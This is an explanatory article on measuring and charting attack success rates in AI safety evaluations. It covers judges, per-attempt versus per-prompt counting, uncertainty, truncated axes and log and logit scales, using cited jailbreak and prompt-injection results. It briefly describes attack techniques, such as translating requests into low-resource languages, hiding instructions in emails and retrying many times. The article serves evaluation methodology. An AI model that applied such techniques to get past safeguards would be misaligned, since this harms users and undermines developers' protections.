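# Axis choices and uncertainty reporting in charts of AI safety and evaluation results

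## What does a chart of attack success rates show?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked prompts, that a judge counts as having made an AI model misbehave. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as help with a phishing website, and both developers and outside researchers test whether an attacker can get around that training. The attacker may be the user, who disguises a forbidden request so that the model complies (a *jailbreak*). The attacker may also hide an instruction in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email in the user's inbox (a *prompt injection*). Testers record each result as a success or a failure, calculate one percentage per model, and often publish the percentages as a bar chart.

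How the testers measured the attack success rate determines whether a lower bar indicates a safer model, as it is meant to. The chart's design also affects how much lower the bar looks.

### What goes into the percentage

A test begins with a list of prompts, which are harmful requests or, for models that act on a computer, staged tasks usually called scenarios. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts that another team had written to break AI companies' usage rules. Of the ten about political activities, they found one that would clearly break OpenAI's rules if a model complied, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. A model that answers a harmless prompt has done nothing wrong, but its answer still raises the attack success rate shown on the chart.

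The testers then apply the attack, which usually changes the prompt before the model receives it, for example by adding a string of odd characters or putting the request inside a story. They also set how many attempts each prompt gets. Finally, a judge, which can be a person, a simple rule or another AI model, decides whether the attack worked.

Different judges can give the same attack very different success rates. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small, freely downloadable models, with the same 50 harmful requests for each. One of the attacks translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and the response back into English. Under a judge that counts a success whenever it finds no refusal phrase, this attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), the highest rate of the eight. Under an AI judge that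 scored whether the response was specific and convincing, it succeeded in 4 of 150 (2.7%), the lowest rate. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model, 31 were just the request translated back into English. Nguyen and colleagues warn that disagreement between judges does not by itself show which one is wrong, but these responses make it fairly clear that the refusal-phrase judge was counting many empty responses as successes.

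An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by a total. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, describe it as an average of ones and zeros, one for each success and zero for each failure. The denominator needs more care because it may count attempts or prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, while the published figures are shares of attack goals, and a tester may have tried many attacks for each goal.

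### Two models and 400 prompts

In a hypothetical test, testers try one attack per prompt against two models, using the same 400 prompts for both. The attacks succeed 12 times against model A and 20 times against model B, so the success rates are 3% and 5%.

Subtracting A's rate from B's gives a difference of 2 percentage points. Dividing that difference by A's rate gives a relative increase of 67%. A's rate is also 40% lower than B's. A chart maker who wants the results to look better can plot the attacks that failed instead. A resisted 97% of attacks and B resisted 95%, so B's bar would be only about 2% shorter than A's. All of these figures correctly describe the same eight prompts. For somebody who expects a million such attacks, percentage points are probably the most useful, since 2 points come to 20,000 extra successes, whereas a relative rise of 67% could also describe an increase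 from 3 successes in a million to 5.

A gap of eight prompts is also small enough for the judge's mistakes to matter. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each of two systems truly succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rates still average 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more real successes against the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes against the second. When true success rates are low, most of the error comes from failed attacks counted as successes. If model B had really failed only 12 times, like model A, a judge that mistook just 2% of B's harmless responses (8 of 388) for harmful ones would produce the whole gap.

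### Repeated attempts

Suppose now that the testers allow ten attempts per prompt and count a prompt as broken if any attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, one attempt on model A would fail with probability 0.97, and all ten would fail with probability 0.97^10, or about 0.74. So the attacker would break about 26% of the prompts. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

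| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B | Gap | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% | 2 points | 67% higher |
| 10 | 26% | 40% | 14 points | 53% higher |
| 100 | 95% | 99% | 4 points | 4% higher |

The models are the same in every row. With enough attempts, even a very low success rate per attempt can produce a tall bar. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success after 90 attempts.

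The effect is large in practice too, and it does not even take an attack. An earlier study had sent 160 unaltered prompts to the model Llama 2 7B once each and reported a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts 50 times each, with the randomness of the model's responses turned up, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of them. (Their judge was not identical to the earlier one, though they expected the two to agree for the most part.)

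However, real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, so the formula tends to overestimate the success rate. Freenor and colleagues repeated each of 384 attacks 50 times against one model, and found that many almost never worked while others worked often. When successes are concentrated like this, extra attempts mostly break prompts that the attacker had already broken. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of the new model Claude Fable 5.1, includes a test of prompt injections in a web browser with extra safeguards off. Of 1,100 attempts, 29 (2.64%) succeeded. At ten attempts per scenario, the formula would predict successes in about 23% of the 110 scenarios, but attacks succeeded in only 10 of them (9%). VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that in one setting, prompt injections against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the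 time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Independent attempts would have brought the rate to practically 100%.

A rate per prompt can't be reliably calculated from a rate per attempt, so a chart has to state which one it plots. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts but at least once in 31 scenarios (78%). The 78% matters more when an attacker can retry freely, but Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot, because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

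The counting rule can even reverse the order of two models. Anthropic also tested its models on 14 scenarios in which they operate a computer through its screen, again with 200 attempts at each. Attackers succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Claude Opus 5, out of 2,800 attempts per model. Fable 5.1 therefore has the lower rate per attempt, 0.07% against 0.18%. But its two failures occurred in different scenarios, while all five of Opus 5's occurred in one, so Fable 5.1 failed at least once in 14% of scenarios and Opus 5 in 7%. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on AI evaluation and safety, ask testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, which at least prevents them from choosing it after seeing how it affects the comparison.

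Some papers count successes differently. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt as broken only if every attempt succeeds, so more attempts make the bar shorter. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a success less weight the more steps it took, because the ordinary rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that used up the whole budget.

### Chance

Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comparable despite the two and five successes, because a difference at such low rates "is not distinguishable from noise". The noise comes partly from the choice of prompts, which are a sample of all those the testers might have written. Many models also respond with some randomness, so a model can refuse a prompt one day and answer it the next.

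If the testers in the invented example repeated their test with 400 new prompts of the same kind, model A would probably not fail exactly 12 times again, and 9 or 16 failures would not be surprising. The *standard error* is roughly how far chance tends to move a measured rate from the rate that an unlimited number of such prompts would give. It is a little under one percentage point for model A and a little over one for model B, which makes the 2-point gap between them less impressive. Testing more prompts would reduce the standard error.

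A *confidence interval* turns the same idea into a range around the measured rate. The usual level is 95%, and the 95% describes the method. If many teams repeated the study and each calculated its own range, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. Any single range either contains it or does not, and its owner cannot tell which. (There are several formulas for the range, and for rates close to 0% they can give noticeably different results.)

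Anthropic reports similar margins for some of its results. In long conversations about elections, Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, responded appropriately 90% of the time, plus or minus 5 points, and Opus 5 did so 91% of the time, plus or minus 4. The one-point difference is much smaller than either margin.

Standard errors and confidence intervals account only for chance. They don't correct for a judge that misclassifies a translation as a crime, or for comparing a success rate based on one attempt with a rate based on fifty. Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about these errors, understandably given the sizes they report. But once the judge and the counting rule are the same for both models, chance is often the remaining reason to doubt a small gap between them.

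### From the percentage to the picture

People draw conclusions from these rates, often from small gaps between them. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, researchers routinely use them to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a defence has made a system safer, or that a new attack beats the old ones. Companies make similar claims about their products. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol", citing its own offline tests and jailbreak testing inside and outside the company. Rates for the best-defended models are now so low that they leave little room for large gaps. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, 0.4% against Opus 5 and 0.6% against the older Claude Fable 5. At 15 attempts, the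 rates were 1.0%, 4.8% and 6.5%, respectively.

Anyone who charts attack success rates must also choose the range and scale of the axis, the type of chart, the order of the models, the labels, and whether to add error bars. Error bars are lines around a plotted value that show a standard error, a confidence interval or some other measure of spread. None of these choices changes the underlying counts.

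A short label can hide which model produced a result. The 9.26% for Fable 5.1 in the coding test is an example. Anthropic explains beside the table that, of the requests that received a valid response, a safety filter had sent 95% to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A bar labeled only "Fable 5.1" would mostly show the failures of a different model. Anthropic's tables also put the best score in each column in bold, with a note that the bolding does not account for the margin of error.

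The axis range is perhaps the easiest thing to change. Model A's 3% bar and model B's 5% bar are both very short on an axis from 0% to 100%. If the axis runs from 0% to 6% instead, model A's bar reaches halfway up the chart and model B's reaches most of the way.

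## How much does a truncated axis change what readers see?

A *truncated axis* starts above zero even though the quantity it shows has a true zero. On an axis from 0% to 6%, the heights of the bars for models A and B are proportional to their attack success rates. If the chart maker starts the axis at 2% instead, only the part of each bar above 2% remains, and model B's bar is three times as tall as model A's.

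### The lie factor

The statistician Edward Tufte introduced a measure of this kind of distortion, the *lie factor*, in 1983. It is the relative change shown in the graphic divided by the relative change in the data, so it equals 1 when bars are drawn in proportion. On the axis that starts at 2%, bar height rises from one unit to three, an increase of 200%. The data rise by 67%, which gives a lie factor of 3.

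For two bars, the lie factor is a/(a − t), where *a* is the smaller value and *t* is where the axis starts, so the larger value doesn't affect it. If the smaller value is 3%, starting the axis at 2.5% gives a lie factor of 6, and starting it at 2.9% gives 30. High scores are especially easy to distort. If the chart instead shows the share of attacks that failed, 97% for A and 95% for B, starting the axis at 90% gives a lie factor of 95/(95 − 90), or 19.

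*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart in which the bar for one tax rate is six times as tall as the bar for another, although the rate itself is only 1.13 times as high. The chart has a lie factor of nearly 40.

The lie factor describes how a chart is drawn, but a reader who checks the labels can still recover 3% and 5% from any of these charts. The lie factor also doesn't depend on where a zero-based axis ends. It is 1 for every axis that starts at zero, even though the gap between A and B is almost 17 times as tall on an axis that ends at 6% as on one that ends at 100%.

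### How big the difference looks

Researchers usually test what people conclude from a chart by showing it to them and asking how big the difference is. Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015), in *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, did this with four kinds of distorted chart, including a bar chart with a truncated axis. The study had 330 participants in all, according to a summary by Ezera (2016) on the blog of the chart software company Infogram.

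In *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019) repeated the truncated-axis test. They showed online workers a bar chart of access to safe drinking water in two invented towns and asked how much better the situation was in one than the other, on a scale from 1 ("slightly better") to 5 ("substantially better"). The average answer was 1.61 when the axis started at zero and 2.81 when it was truncated, with 75 people in each group. Both averages were consistent with Pandey and colleagues' earlier results.

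Everyone in that test judged the same data, so the result might depend partly on that example. Correll and colleagues instead showed each of 40 people 48 different charts, half bar charts and half line charts. The axes started at 0%, 25% or 50%, and the first and last values differed by 12.5% or 25%. Participants rated the difference, or the speed of the change, from 1 to 5. Their ratings rose with each increase in the axis's starting point, and the researchers found no significant difference between bars and lines.

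Starting the axis at 25% instead of 0% raised the average rating by 0.36 points, much less than the 1.2 points in the drinking-water test. The size of the effect varies, presumably with how much of the axis is missing and perhaps also with what people can compare the chart with. Participants in the study by Correll and colleagues saw eight charts covering the full range of differences before they gave the ratings that counted.

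*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which 83.5% of participants perceived differences as larger when the axis was truncated. Scores on a test of graph literacy, the ability to read and understand charts, did not predict how strongly a person was affected. PhD students in both quantitative fields and the humanities were also susceptible. Ritchie and colleagues found lower ratings among people who were familiar with charts, and took this as a sign that such people are harder to deceive. But they pooled the answers to accurate and truncated charts, so these people may give lower ratings whether or not the axis is truncated.

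Most participants in these studies were online workers or students, and they read charts about drinking water, exam scores or company profits, not AI results. People who read system cards for a living may be less affected, but the results for PhD students suggest that expertise protects readers only partly, at best.

A more basic problem with the rating experiments is that nobody knows the right rating. A participant who answers 3 for the truncated chart and 2 for the full one has been inconsistent, but either answer might be the better one. Correll and colleagues acknowledge that no single rule can determine how important a difference should look in every subject area.

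Witt (2019), in *Graph Construction*, got around the problem by borrowing a convention from psychology. Psychologists often express the difference between two groups in standard deviations (SDs), where one SD is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average. By convention, a difference of 0.8 SDs is big. Witt simulated test scores with differences from 0 to 0.8 SDs, plotted each result on three axes, and asked students whether the effect was absent, small, medium or big. (These were five small experiments, with 9 to 20 students each. The paper gives the total as 57, although the groups add up to 71.)

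On an axis from 0 to 100, the students called 86% of the effects absent or small, although half were medium or big. On an axis just wide enough to show the data, they called 49% of the real effects big, although at most a third were. They did best when the axis covered one to two standard deviations. By this standard, a full axis can mislead people about as badly as a truncated one, by making effects look too small.

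### Reading the numbers correctly

Truncating the axis inflated ratings even when people had to read the values first. To test whether the effect came from ignoring the axis labels, Correll and colleagues had another 25 participants type in the values of the first and last bars before rating the difference. The ratings still rose with truncation, but the errors in the change that participants reported did not. Individual values were harder to read when the axis started at 25%, possibly because the halfway point is then an awkward 62.5%.

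Reading a value and judging how much it matters are therefore separate outcomes, so an experiment can find an effect on one without the other. This explains most of the apparent conflict with *To Cut or Not To Cut?* (Long and Kay, 2024), which found that truncation often does no harm. Its 122 participants saw bar charts of monthly profits in two years. Each did one of four tasks: say which of two months had the bigger gap between the years, say which had the bigger percentage change, estimate one gap, or estimate one ratio.

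Truncation hardly affected how participants judged gaps. It changed their chance of picking the bigger gap by 0.3 percentage points or less for most kinds of chart and by about 1 point for the rest. This is because truncation stretches every gap on a chart by the same factor, so the bigger gap stays bigger. When participants estimated a gap, 52% of their answers were exactly right.

Truncating an axis can change which of two relative increases looks larger. Suppose that attacks in English succeed against one model 20% of the time and translated attacks succeed 30% of the time, and that the rates for a second model are 10% and 14%. Translation raises the rate by 50% for the first model and by 40% for the second. If the axis starts at 5%, the first model's bars are 15 and 25 units tall, a rise of 67%, and the second model's are 5 and 9 units tall, a rise of 80%. Translation then appears to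 affect the second model more. In this example, any starting point above about 3.3% reverses the order.

Long and Kay call a truncation *non-monotonic* if it reverses which of two pairs of bars shows the bigger relative rise. Non-monotonic truncation lowered readers' chance of picking the pair with the bigger percentage change by 12.5 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 19.5). Truncation that kept the order had no clear effect on that task. A reversal cannot happen when one pair has the bigger absolute gap and the other has the bigger percentage change.

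Conditions in this study favored accurate reading. Participants practiced on four charts with feedback, their questions had right answers, and the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. The average answer took between 14 and 21 seconds. A safety researcher who wants to know model B's success rate can read a truncated chart in the same way. Someone who scrolls past the chart in a news feed probably takes away only an impression, which is closer to what the rating experiments measure.

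Without practice, people can also get the numbers wrong. Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading graphs in context*, showed 247 US adults a line chart of an invented bird's population and asked by what percentage the population had grown, which was about 16%. People who saw an axis starting at zero estimated 19% on average, and those who saw a truncated axis estimated 29%.

Driessen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the axis had no significant effect, and their paper is subtitled "Less misleading than expected". They base this conclusion on a statistical model that includes graph literacy and lets the effect of the axis vary with it. In such a model, the figure listed for the axis (5.7 percentage points, with an interval from −6.9 to 18.2) applies to a person whose literacy score is zero, but the average score was about 1.7. At that score, the model implies an effect of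 about 9 points. Driessen and colleagues found the same effect when they left literacy out, with a much narrower interval of 5.9 to 12.4. So the truncated chart did mislead their participants about the size of the increase, and the subtitle is too optimistic.

### Do warnings, break marks or context help?

The traditional advice for charts that need a truncated axis is to make the cut obvious. In 1939, the engineer Willard Brinton recommended drawing the bottom of such a chart like a torn sheet of paper. Correll and colleagues tested two modern versions on 32 people, one with a visible break through the axis and bars, and one with bars that faded out towards the bottom. Neither produced reliably lower ratings than an ordinary truncated chart. The overall comparison was borderline (p = 0.05), and with so few people the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a break mark clearly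 does not solve the problem.

The effect of truncation persisted in studies by Yang and colleagues even after they had explained it to participants. Without the explanation, PhD students in quantitative fields were slightly more resistant than other participants, perhaps because they already knew about the effect.

Showing people the full chart works better. Ritchie and colleagues built a chart that switched between the truncated and zero-based axes while the reader held down a button. The average rating fell from 2.81 to 1.88 when people saw the truncated version first. The researchers had expected the chart to help most when people saw the zero-based version first and formed their impression from that, but the rating then fell only to 2.12, which was not a significant improvement. The two orders did not differ significantly from each other, so it would be premature to recommend one of them.

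In *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, Wijnker, Burger and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on 130 young people who were in Dutch vocational education or had just left it. The misleading charts were truncated-axis bar charts, wrongly scaled pictograms and 3D pie charts. Participants rated the difference shown in each chart from 0 to 100, and their ratings fell by 10 points when they saw a corrected version of the same chart. The benefit mostly did not carry over to other charts. Misleading charts were rated 8.4 points higher than accurate ones before the corrections, and new misleading charts were still rated 6.0 points higher afterwards.

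The researchers also asked ten students to think aloud as they read the charts. Many noticed that an axis did not start at zero but drew no conclusion from it. One read out that the axis ran from 250 to 550 in steps of 50 and said nothing more about it. After the corrections, the students spotted almost every truncated bar chart. But one remarked that you have to keep looking at the numbers, and that the picture influences you a lot anyway.

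Wijnker and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment with a general audience, the most effective correction was to put the accurate chart next to the misleading one. So if a developer wants to show a small gap in close-up, a second panel with the full axis is a better safeguard than a zigzag on the axis. Accurate text may not be enough, since Ritchie and colleagues cite earlier research in which a misleading chart still deceived people who also read a correct explanation.

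It is less clear whether the story around a chart weakens the effect. Driessen and colleagues told some participants that the invented bird was endangered and others that it was an invasive species that damaged its environment, then asked them to rate how good or bad the situation was on a five-point scale. The story changed the ratings by 1.86 points and the truncated axis by only 0.25. But the story was almost bound to have the larger effect, because the same increase is good news about an endangered bird and bad news about an invasive one. Truncation also made the situation look slightly better under both stories, which makes little sense if participants were reacting to a steeper rise, since that would be worse news about an invasive species. Still, truncation raised their estimates of the increase under both stories. The students whom Wijnker and colleagues interviewed also confused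 the size of a difference with how serious or believable they found the topic.

### Where should the axis start?

Chart designers have argued about this for decades, mostly without experiments. Four of the possible axes for the 3% and 5% example look like this on a chart 10 cm tall:

| Axis | Model A's bar | Model B's bar | Gap | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0.3 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.2 cm | 1 |
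| 0% to 29% | 1.0 cm | 1.7 cm | 0.7 cm | 1 |
| 0% to 6% | 5.0 cm | 8.3 cm | 3.3 cm | 1 |
| 2% to 6% | 2.5 cm | 7.5 cm | 5.0 cm | 3 |

In *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954), Darrell Huff took the strictest view, that charts of positive values, including line charts, should start at zero. He wrote that in a truncated chart "nothing has been falsified—except the impression that it gives". The chart software company Tableau calls people who hold this view "Anathemists" on its blog (2020). The experiments support Huff's claim that truncation gives a false impression.

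The usual objection to starting an axis at zero is that it can hide a difference that matters. Correll and colleagues cite a chart tweeted by *National Review* that made global warming illegible by plotting global temperatures on an axis starting at 0 degrees Fahrenheit. An axis from 0% to 100% similarly shrinks the gap between models A and B to 2 millimetres, which is easy to overlook. This is a good reason to avoid the full axis but a weak reason to truncate, because the axis from 0% to 6% also starts at zero and shows the gap clearly.

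Huff's rule is easy to follow when attack success rates are low. The values are so close to zero that including it takes little space, and starting the axis at 2% would only widen the gap from 3.3 cm to 5 cm. The rule is much harder to follow on a chart of failed attacks, where the values are far from zero, but the chart maker can often plot the successes instead.

A second group of authors applies the rule to bars but not to lines. Alberto Cairo argues in *How Charts Lie* (2019) that a bar represents a value by its length, which truncation distorts, while a line uses position and angle. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who run a website on misleading statistics, make a similar argument based on a principle they call proportional ink. They argue that the amount of ink in a bar should be proportional to the quantity it represents, and that a line doesn't use ink this way. Tufte makes an exception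 for data over time, to avoid leaving a lot of empty space just to show zero.

For models A and B, these authors would require a zero baseline if the chart has bars. A line would be a poor substitute for the bars, since it suggests a continuous path from one model to the other. If the chart followed a single model whose rate rose from 3% to 5% over a year, they would accept a line on an axis from 2% to 6%. The argument about length is sound but incomplete, because Correll and colleagues found that truncation exaggerated differences in line charts about as much as in bar charts. The journalist Chad Skelton's rule for line charts seems better. Skelton would start most of them at zero, unless zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperature, or a small but important change would otherwise be hard to see. Neither exception applies here, because zero successful attacks is not arbitrary and an axis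 from 0% to 6% shows the change.

Witt recommends fitting the axis to the size of a meaningful effect, with a range of about 1.5 standard deviations (SDs). For attacks that either succeed or fail, the SD is the square root of p(1 − p), where *p* is the success rate. At 4%, halfway between the two models, the SD is about 19.6 percentage points, so the range should be about 29 points. An axis of that length centred on 4% would extend well below zero. Witt allows adjustments to avoid impossible values, so the axis could run from 0% to 29% instead.

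On that axis the gap looks small, and at 0.1 SDs it is small by the convention in psychology. But that convention was not made for rare and harmful events. A rise from 3% to 5% could matter a lot to a company that handles a million attacks, however much individual outcomes vary. Witt says that the 1.5 SD rule does not extend to fields where the SD is irrelevant to the importance of an effect, and AI safety is probably one of them. The apparent size of a difference should still reflect its importance, but importance has to be judged by another standard, such as the smallest change that would make a developer add a safeguard. Witt also leaves open whether bar charts should follow the rule, because a truncated bar can suggest that one value is twice another when it is not.

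Correll and colleagues argue that every axis range makes a difference look larger or smaller, so charts can't simply be divided into honest and deceptive ones. Designers have to decide what size of effect they want to convey and take responsibility for that choice. Long and Kay say that designers can truncate the axis if readers need only the gap, but should start it at zero, or at least low enough to keep the order of the ratios, if readers need ratios. In the example, an axis from 2% to 6% would work for a reader who wants to know how many more attacks succeed against B. But a reader who used the bar heights to judge how many times as vulnerable B is would get three, when the answer is 1.67.

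Choosing the axis by the reader's task is the most defensible of the four positions, but designers can only do it if they know what their readers will do. The developer of a new model usually doesn't know, because the same chart goes to safety researchers, customers and journalists. Long and Kay say that a fixed truncated axis is probably inappropriate in that situation. For published charts of attack success rates, then, choosing by task mostly means starting the axis at zero, as Huff advised, and the designer still has to choose where it ends.

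An axis that ends at 6% works well as long as every model on the chart is about as robust as A and B. If the developer adds an older model that fails 60% of the time, the axis has to reach 60%, and the bars for A and B shrink to 0.5 cm and 0.8 cm. Starting the axis at zero doesn't prevent this. The shrinking is one reason some chart makers use a log scale, which has no zero.

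## Which scale suits rates close to 0% or 100%?

On a log scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 1% to 10% is as tall as the step from 10% to 100%, because each multiplies the rate by ten. If the axis runs from *L* to *H*, a rate *p* appears at log(p/L) / log(H/L) of the full height. On an axis from 0.1% to 100%, model A's 3% is 49% of the way up and model B's 5% is 57%. Both points stay at those heights when the developer adds an older model that fails 60% of the time.

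The gap between A and B fills about 7% of this axis, compared with 2% of a linear axis from 0% to 100% and half of a linear axis from 2% to 6%. Readers who want to know what share of all attacks succeeds need the full linear axis, which shows that the share is small for both models. The log axis suits readers who want to know how many times as often B fails as A, especially on a chart that also includes much weaker models. The axis from 2% to 6% shows the gap in percentage points most clearly, but it has the drawbacks of any truncated axis.

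### Successful attacks, failed attacks and the logit scale

A log scale spreads out rates near 0% and compresses rates near 100%. On a 10 cm axis from 0.1% to 100%, attack success rates of 3% and 5% are 7.4 mm apart. If the chart shows the same results as failure rates, 97% and 95%, the points are 0.3 mm apart and practically merge. Distance on a log scale depends on the ratio between two values, and 5 is 67% more than 3, while 97 is only 2% more than 95.

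The *logit scale* avoids this problem. It plots the logarithm of the odds, and the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The odds of a successful attack are about 1 to 32 for model A and 1 to 19 for model B. Their logits are −3.48 and −2.94, a difference of 0.53. Counting failed attacks instead inverts the odds to 32 to 1 and 19 to 1, which changes only the sign of their logarithms. The logits become 3.48 and 2.94, and the difference is still 0.53.

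The table shows how far apart three pairs of rates would be on a chart 10 cm tall. The rates in each pair differ by two percentage points.

| Rates | Linear, 0% to 100% | Log, 0.1% to 100% | Logit, 0.1% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 5% | 2.0 mm | 7.4 mm | 3.8 mm |
| 49% and 51% | 2.0 mm | 0.6 mm | 0.6 mm |
| 95% and 97% | 2.0 mm | 0.3 mm | 3.8 mm |

In a course handout on charts, Dushoff and Bolker (2018) call log odds the natural distance for probabilities. They ask which probability compares with 50% as 2% compares with 1%. Adding one percentage point gives 51%, which is barely different from 50%, and doubling gives 100%, which is a certainty, so neither answer is very satisfying. Doubling the odds gives about 67%.

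Log and logit axes look almost the same for low attack success rates. When *p* is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the odds nearly equal the rate. The gap between A and B, for example, is 0.51 in natural logarithms and 0.53 in logits. A log axis is the better choice here because more readers are familiar with it. A logit axis becomes useful when a chart includes rates near both 0% and 100%. For instance, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attackers in Gray Swan's prompt injection tests broke Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time when they had 15 attempts. Anthropic reported a rate of 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a Gray Swan benchmark with the same number of attempts.

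The drawback of the logit scale is that few people think in odds. If attacks succeed 50% of the time against one model and 75% against another, the odds of success are three times as high against the second. A reader could easily think that attacks succeed three times as often against it, when they succeed 1.5 times as often.

### Where does a log axis put 0%?

A log axis can't show 0%, because it places 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and so on at equal intervals and would have to be infinitely long to reach zero. A logit axis can't show 0% or 100%. Neither axis can therefore show the best possible attack success rate, which is 0%. For example, neither could plot the result for the 369 coding requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, where no attack succeeded.

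Most of the ways chart makers get around this can mislead. If they leave the model out, readers may think nobody tested it. If they put its point on the bottom edge of an axis that starts at 0.1%, its rate looks like 0.1%. If they replace zero with a small number, their choice of number determines how much better the model looks. Suppose a third model resists all 400 attacks in the invented test. Counting half a success gives a rate of 0.125%, 24 times lower than model A's. Plotting the model at 0.01% makes its rate look 300 times lower.

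Another workaround is to plot log(1 + *x*), which is zero when *x* is zero. Dushoff and Bolker consider this usually acceptable for a picture but often unwise for analysis, and warn that it tends to involve arbitrary choices. One such choice is the unit. If *x* is a percentage (model A's value is 3), the gap between A and B fills 8.8% of an axis from 0% to 100%. If *x* is a proportion (model A's value is 0.03), the gap fills 2.8%, and the scale is almost linear.

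A separate slot below a visible break in the axis, labeled "0 of 400", is clearer than any of these. It avoids a made-up ratio, and the label shows how many attacks failed. The chart maker can also plot an upper bound for the true rate.

The missing zero is also a problem for bars, which have no natural starting point on a log axis. B's bar is 15% taller than A's if the axis starts at 0.1% and 46% taller if it starts at 1%, although B's rate is 67% higher. Bergstrom and West's principle of proportional ink would rule out such bars. *Logarithmic scales*, a page on their Calling Bullshit website, is "of two minds", since the principle should not get in the way of effective communication. The page finds it worse to plot the logarithms themselves on a linear axis, because a reader who misses the word "log" in the title gets a completely wrong idea of the data. Labels such as 1%, 10% and 100%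 are harder to miss. Dots avoid the problem with bars because they mark positions and have no length to compare.

### When do percentage points matter, and when do ratios?

When the number of attacks is known, a change in percentage points can be converted directly into a number of successful attacks, and into an amount of harm if each success does about the same damage. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes results from competitions in which people try to break AI models. It lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. Lowering that rate by one percentage point would have prevented about 57,000 breaks, as would lowering a rate from 50% to 49% over the same number of attempts. A linear axis shows both improvements as the same size, so it suits a company that can predict roughly how many attacks it will face.

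Ratios matter more when the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of 1/p attempts for the first success, which is about 33 against model A and 20 against model B. Lowering a rate from 3% to 2.9% raises the average from 33 attempts to 34. Lowering it from 0.2% to 0.1% raises the average from 500 to 1,000, although the change in percentage points is the same. Real attempts are not independent, so these averages are rough, but the second reduction clearly hinders the attacker more. It also covers a much greater distance on a log axis.

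The slogan "times safer" has no fixed meaning. A company that counts successful attacks could say that model A is "1.7 times safer" than model B, while a competitor that counts failed attacks could say that A is only 1.02 times as safe. A chart that uses the phrase should at least print both rates next to it. Similar ratios can also come from different gaps. In Gray Swan's results for requests about chemical weapons, attackers with one attempt broke OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3% of the time. The ratio is 1.6, about the same as between B and A, but the gap is 0.9 percentage points instead of 2.

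Ratios between very low rates are also unstable. In the computer-use test described earlier, two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5, too few to tell the models apart. On a log axis from 0.01% to 100%, the gap between their rates per attempt would still be 1.8 times as tall as the gap between models A and B. One more success against Fable 5.1 would shrink it by almost half. A log axis gives the most room to the rates based on the fewest successes, so leaving out the uncertainty is riskier on a log axis than on a full linear one, where such a gap would be too small to see.

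### How well do people read log scales?

Even scientists often misread log scales. In *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America. Ecologists have reason to know log scales, since 22% of the papers in the journal *Ecology* in 2015 included at least one log axis. The survey drew 988 responses, 623 of them complete, and randomly showed each graph with either two linear axes or two log axes. By the study's overall measure, 93% of respondents interpreted the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the log graphs. On one question, 86% were correct with the linear graph and 9% with the log graph.

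The survey went to about 8,000 addresses, and roughly one person in eight responded. It left out graphs with a single log axis, as Menge and colleagues explain in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation*, their account of the project. Two log axes can change the shape of a relationship in ways that are hard to picture, whereas a chart of attack success rates usually has model names along one axis. The figure of 56% is therefore probably too pessimistic for a simple chart of a few models, but it is a bad sign that so many professional scientists struggled.

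In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents a graph of total US COVID-19 deaths, with the death count on either a linear or a log axis. They asked whether deaths had increased more between March 31 and April 6 or between April 6 and April 12. About 84% of those shown the linear graph answered correctly, against 41% of those shown the log graph. For a similar question about an invented infection, the figures were 92% and 10%.

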